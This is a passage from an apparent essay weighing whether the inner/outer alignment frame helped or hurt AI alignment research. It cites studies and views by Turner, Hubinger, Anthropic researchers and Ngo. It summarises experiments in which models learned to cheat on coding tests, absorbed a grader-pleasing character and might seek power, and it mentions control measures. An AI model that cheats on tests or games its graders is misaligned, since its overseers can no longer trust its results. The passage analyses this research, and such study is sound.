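Pope's version of the charge implies that progress should come quickly once people drop the mistaken assumptions. Turner came close to setting a deadline for this. He wrote in his essay that he would grow more pessimistic about studying how loss shapes a network if, "within about a year's time", the chisel view had not led to experimentally confirmed insights that nobody would have reached without it. This was a test of whether the view was useful to researchers. He added that failing it would not make the view false, because training would still work by changing the network's parameters.

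The year ended around December 2023. A reader later asked him in the essay's comments what he now thought, and he doesn't seem to have replied there. His published research includes at least four candidates.

In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always near the top-right corner during training. They found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and by editing these channels they could partly steer the agent towards other places. The network pursued several goals, depending on the situation. This is good evidence for Turner's view that a trained system needn't have a single objective. But they studied the network only after it was trained, so we can learn little from the result about how rewards had produced those goals.

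The same year, Turner and others showed that they could steer a language model without training it further. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second prompt's internal activations from the first's. When they added the difference to the model's activations while it was writing something else, its text shifted towards the first prompt. Many researchers took up the technique. However, Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, by a more laborious method and without the chisel view, so it is doubtful that activation steering meets Turner's second condition.

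The later candidates fit the chisel view better. In ordinary training, any example can change any part of the network. In October 2024, Alex Cloud, Turner and colleagues described gradient routing, in which developers decide which parts each kind of example can change. For instance, they can direct everything the network learns about a dangerous subject into one region and then delete that region. This gives developers control over how training shapes the network that they could not get by choosing a better objective alone, but the method came about ten months late.

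In August 2025 Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner published the result that tests the chisel view most directly. They prompted a model to cheat on coding problems and discarded every answer in which it cheated. They then trained the model on the remaining honest answers, with the prompt to cheat removed, and it cheated more often afterwards. The written reasoning that came with the honest answers had still discussed cheating, and the training apparently reinforced that reasoning along with the answers. A developer who checked only whether the rewards were correct would have found nothing wrong, because every answer they rewarded was one they wanted.

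This result came about twenty months late and may not have depended on the chisel view. Someone using the inner-outer frame could have designed the same experiment and described the result as an inner failure despite perfect feedback. On the fairest reading, Turner got confirmed results within his year but can't easily show that they depended on his view, and the work closest to that view came later. This shows that the approach was worth pursuing, but it is much weaker evidence than antibiotics provided for the bacterial theory of ulcers.

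### Better training and a harder problem

Two statements from Anthropic in 2026 seem to conflict on how difficult alignment is. In May, Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some alignment training affects behaviour in situations very unlike the training. When they trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, the models almost stopped misbehaving on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

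In December, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that carried over and one that didn't, which is compatible with Lindsey's description of how often training fails to carry over. Together they suggest that the choice of training examples matters a great deal and that nobody can yet choose them reliably.

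Turner could reasonably take some encouragement from the May result, because the examples that worked best did not look like the behaviour the developers wanted, much as a treat for lifted paws does not look like a dog standing up. A defender of the frame could just as accurately call this progress on inner alignment in its 2025 sense, which is about how models generalize.

Neither result shows whether the frame helped or harmed the field, because each comes from the one history that happened. If someone thinks results like these had a 40% chance of appearing by 2026 whether or not the frame had set the field back, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the results don't change their odds that the frame did harm. To raise those odds, a critic would have to argue that researchers would have found the same thing sooner without the frame. They could not have found it in 2019, when no language model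 could give sensible advice about an ethical dilemma, so any delay must have been fairly short.

Dated estimates from people who use the frame are more useful for judging whether it distorted their beliefs. Hubinger gives some in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which inner alignment could turn out to be a catastrophic problem, and he returned to them in November 2025:

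| How misalignment could arise | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned agent | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning accidentally selects a misaligned persona, one of the characters a language model can play | 10–15% | Seen in practice, but only in easy forms |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

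He lowered the first estimate because models trained on much more text had remained predictors. A person with undistorted beliefs would do the same, but he had already thought this route unlikely, so the revision was easy to make.

He also considered most current models "pretty well aligned". He remained pessimistic because he thought developers had met only the easy versions of both problems. In November 2025 people could still read what a model had done and judge it, and misaligned models tended to write down their bad intentions where anyone could see them. A critic may object that this argument allows any success to count as an easy case. Hubinger names conditions that would test it, such as training models to run a business profitably over a long period, but most of these had not yet arisen when he wrote.

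Other people have used the same two terms and reached much more hopeful conclusions. One argued that outer alignment had turned out easier than many had expected, but allowed that inner alignment might still be hard. In mid-2025 another argued that inner alignment was "basically solved", because developers could train models from the start on plenty of labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. If the frame makes its users more pessimistic, the effect is too weak to make them all agree. It could still make them more pessimistic on average, but nobody has measured whether it does.

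### What Hubinger kept

Hubinger still uses outer and inner alignment as the two main headings for why alignment might be hard, but the split mostly disappears in his proposals for what researchers should do. Only some of them fit clearly under one heading. Scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise systems smarter than they are, is outer alignment as he now defines it, and learning to predict how models will generalize is inner alignment. Interpretability helps with both. Control, another proposal, aims to get useful and safe work out of a model even if alignment has failed.

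His proposal for character training is the most relevant to Turner's complaint. Developers would teach a model in detail what a well-aligned AI is like, then train it only on the traits that are easy to check, in the hope that the others follow. He cites an experiment that did something similar with a bad character. Researchers trained a model on invented documents about AIs that try to please the systems that grade them, then rewarded some of the traits in the documents, and the model also picked up the rest.

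He also mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to cheat there but is less likely to become misaligned in other ways. The reward is the same with or without the message, but the model learns something different from it.

Turner could have used either technique to illustrate the chisel view. In both, developers get the character they want from a reward that doesn't fully express it. So in 2025 the frame's best-known user was recommending much the sort of method that the frame supposedly keeps people from seeing. He may have had to loosen the definitions to recommend them, since neither technique fits a plan to write the right objective and then make a model optimize it. But he did loosen them, starting a year before Turner's essay.

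### What rests on memory

There is little evidence that the frame diverted effort. When Hubinger asked for examples, the critical reviewer of the 2019 paper gave only a short list. Researchers also spent time restating the definitions, as dated posts show. Defenders can cite the laboratory demonstrations of misgeneralized goals as support for the frame, but people can use many of those results without accepting it. Nobody has added up the hours on either side, and Turner's estimate of tens of thousands of hours concerns a different mistake.

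Another frame may have had more influence on what people worked on. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, looks back at a 2016 essay in which Paul Christiano argued that developers might build very capable AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that researchers should therefore try to align systems of that kind. According to Morgan S, this became more or less the field's standard way of thinking, even among people who had forgotten the original arguments. If that is right, Christiano's older frame may have led to some of the work that critics blame on the inner-outer frame.

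The charge of unfair dismissal is supported by even less evidence. It rests mainly on the reviewer's impression of how people regarded reward learning, which he admitted he might be imagining. No one has published a search of the forums for examples of such dismissal.

*What just happened?* does contain a documented case of unfair dismissal, but the inner/outer frame wasn't the cause. Ngo looked up an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he feared that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. The vote is on record, but the only evidence of his motive is his memory. A similar admission from someone who had rejected a proposal merely because it left inner alignment unsolved would be good evidence for the critics, but none has come to light.

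### Ngo blames incentives

Ngo's own explanation of what went wrong barely involves the inner-outer frame. He argues that alignment researchers spent a decade helping to advance AI capabilities while believing, or telling others, that they were making AI safer. They justified each project by its likely effect on the future. Because so many futures are possible, people can nearly always imagine one in which their favourite project helps, and at an AI company, money, prestige and closeness to power influence which one they imagine. Colleagues rarely objected because they feared criticizing powerful people and tended to assume good faith.

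His clearest example is the "overhang" argument that if developers hold back now, unused resources will pile up and make later progress more sudden, so it is safer to move faster today. This works only if something else limits progress in the long run. People who wanted to improve algorithms assumed that computer chips would be the limit, and others found reasons to speed up investment or recruitment. Together they had a safety argument for accelerating every input, which left none to act as the limit.

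Ngo also points out that alignment researchers at all three leading companies first scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning from human feedback. He recalls that some at DeepMind had argued that language models were the safer path because they relied less on reinforcement learning. He takes the later addition of reinforcement learning as evidence that such arguments were insincere. That inference is too strong, since a person could sincerely fear agents trained entirely by reinforcement learning and still see little danger in a small amount of it.

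His account has the usual weaknesses of a retrospective. Much of it is recollection, he wrote it after everyone had seen what followed ChatGPT's release, and he is promoting his own alternative of slower, more scientific research. After receiving further evidence, he also withdrew his accusation that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back an influential paper. One commenter offered the simpler explanation that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. If so, the field could have ended up where it did without anyone making an avoidable mistake.

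Still, Ngo's view is awkward for critics of the frame. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* lists inner and outer alignment among the concepts that set the alignment community apart from mainstream machine learning, and Ngo thinks the community's concepts repeatedly proved better at describing language models. He regrets that researchers, including himself, tried so hard to translate them into mainstream terms. A list of errors quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* includes his complaint that they gave up clarity for "conformity to the ML ontology". But the successes he describes in detail involve other concepts, such as giving an AI instructions in ordinary language, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, so they support the inner-outer split only indirectly.

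If incentives shaped research more than the frame did, people who shared the frame would have worked on different things depending on who employed them. The largest choices roughly fit that pattern. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also talked about inner alignment, but they concentrated on theory and kept much of their work unpublished to avoid advancing capabilities, while researchers at OpenAI built language models. A commenter from a small research group called ACS said that similar restraint had hurt the group. In early 2023 it had discussed several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to write them up. According to the commenter, the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and finding funding.

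Money and power do much less to explain the choices that Turner and Pope criticize. A theorist writing on the Alignment Forum in 2020 had little to gain financially from studying how networks learn to search instead of how they come to value things. If researchers in that small group neglected the second question, the frame is still a plausible reason, despite Ngo's argument about incentives.
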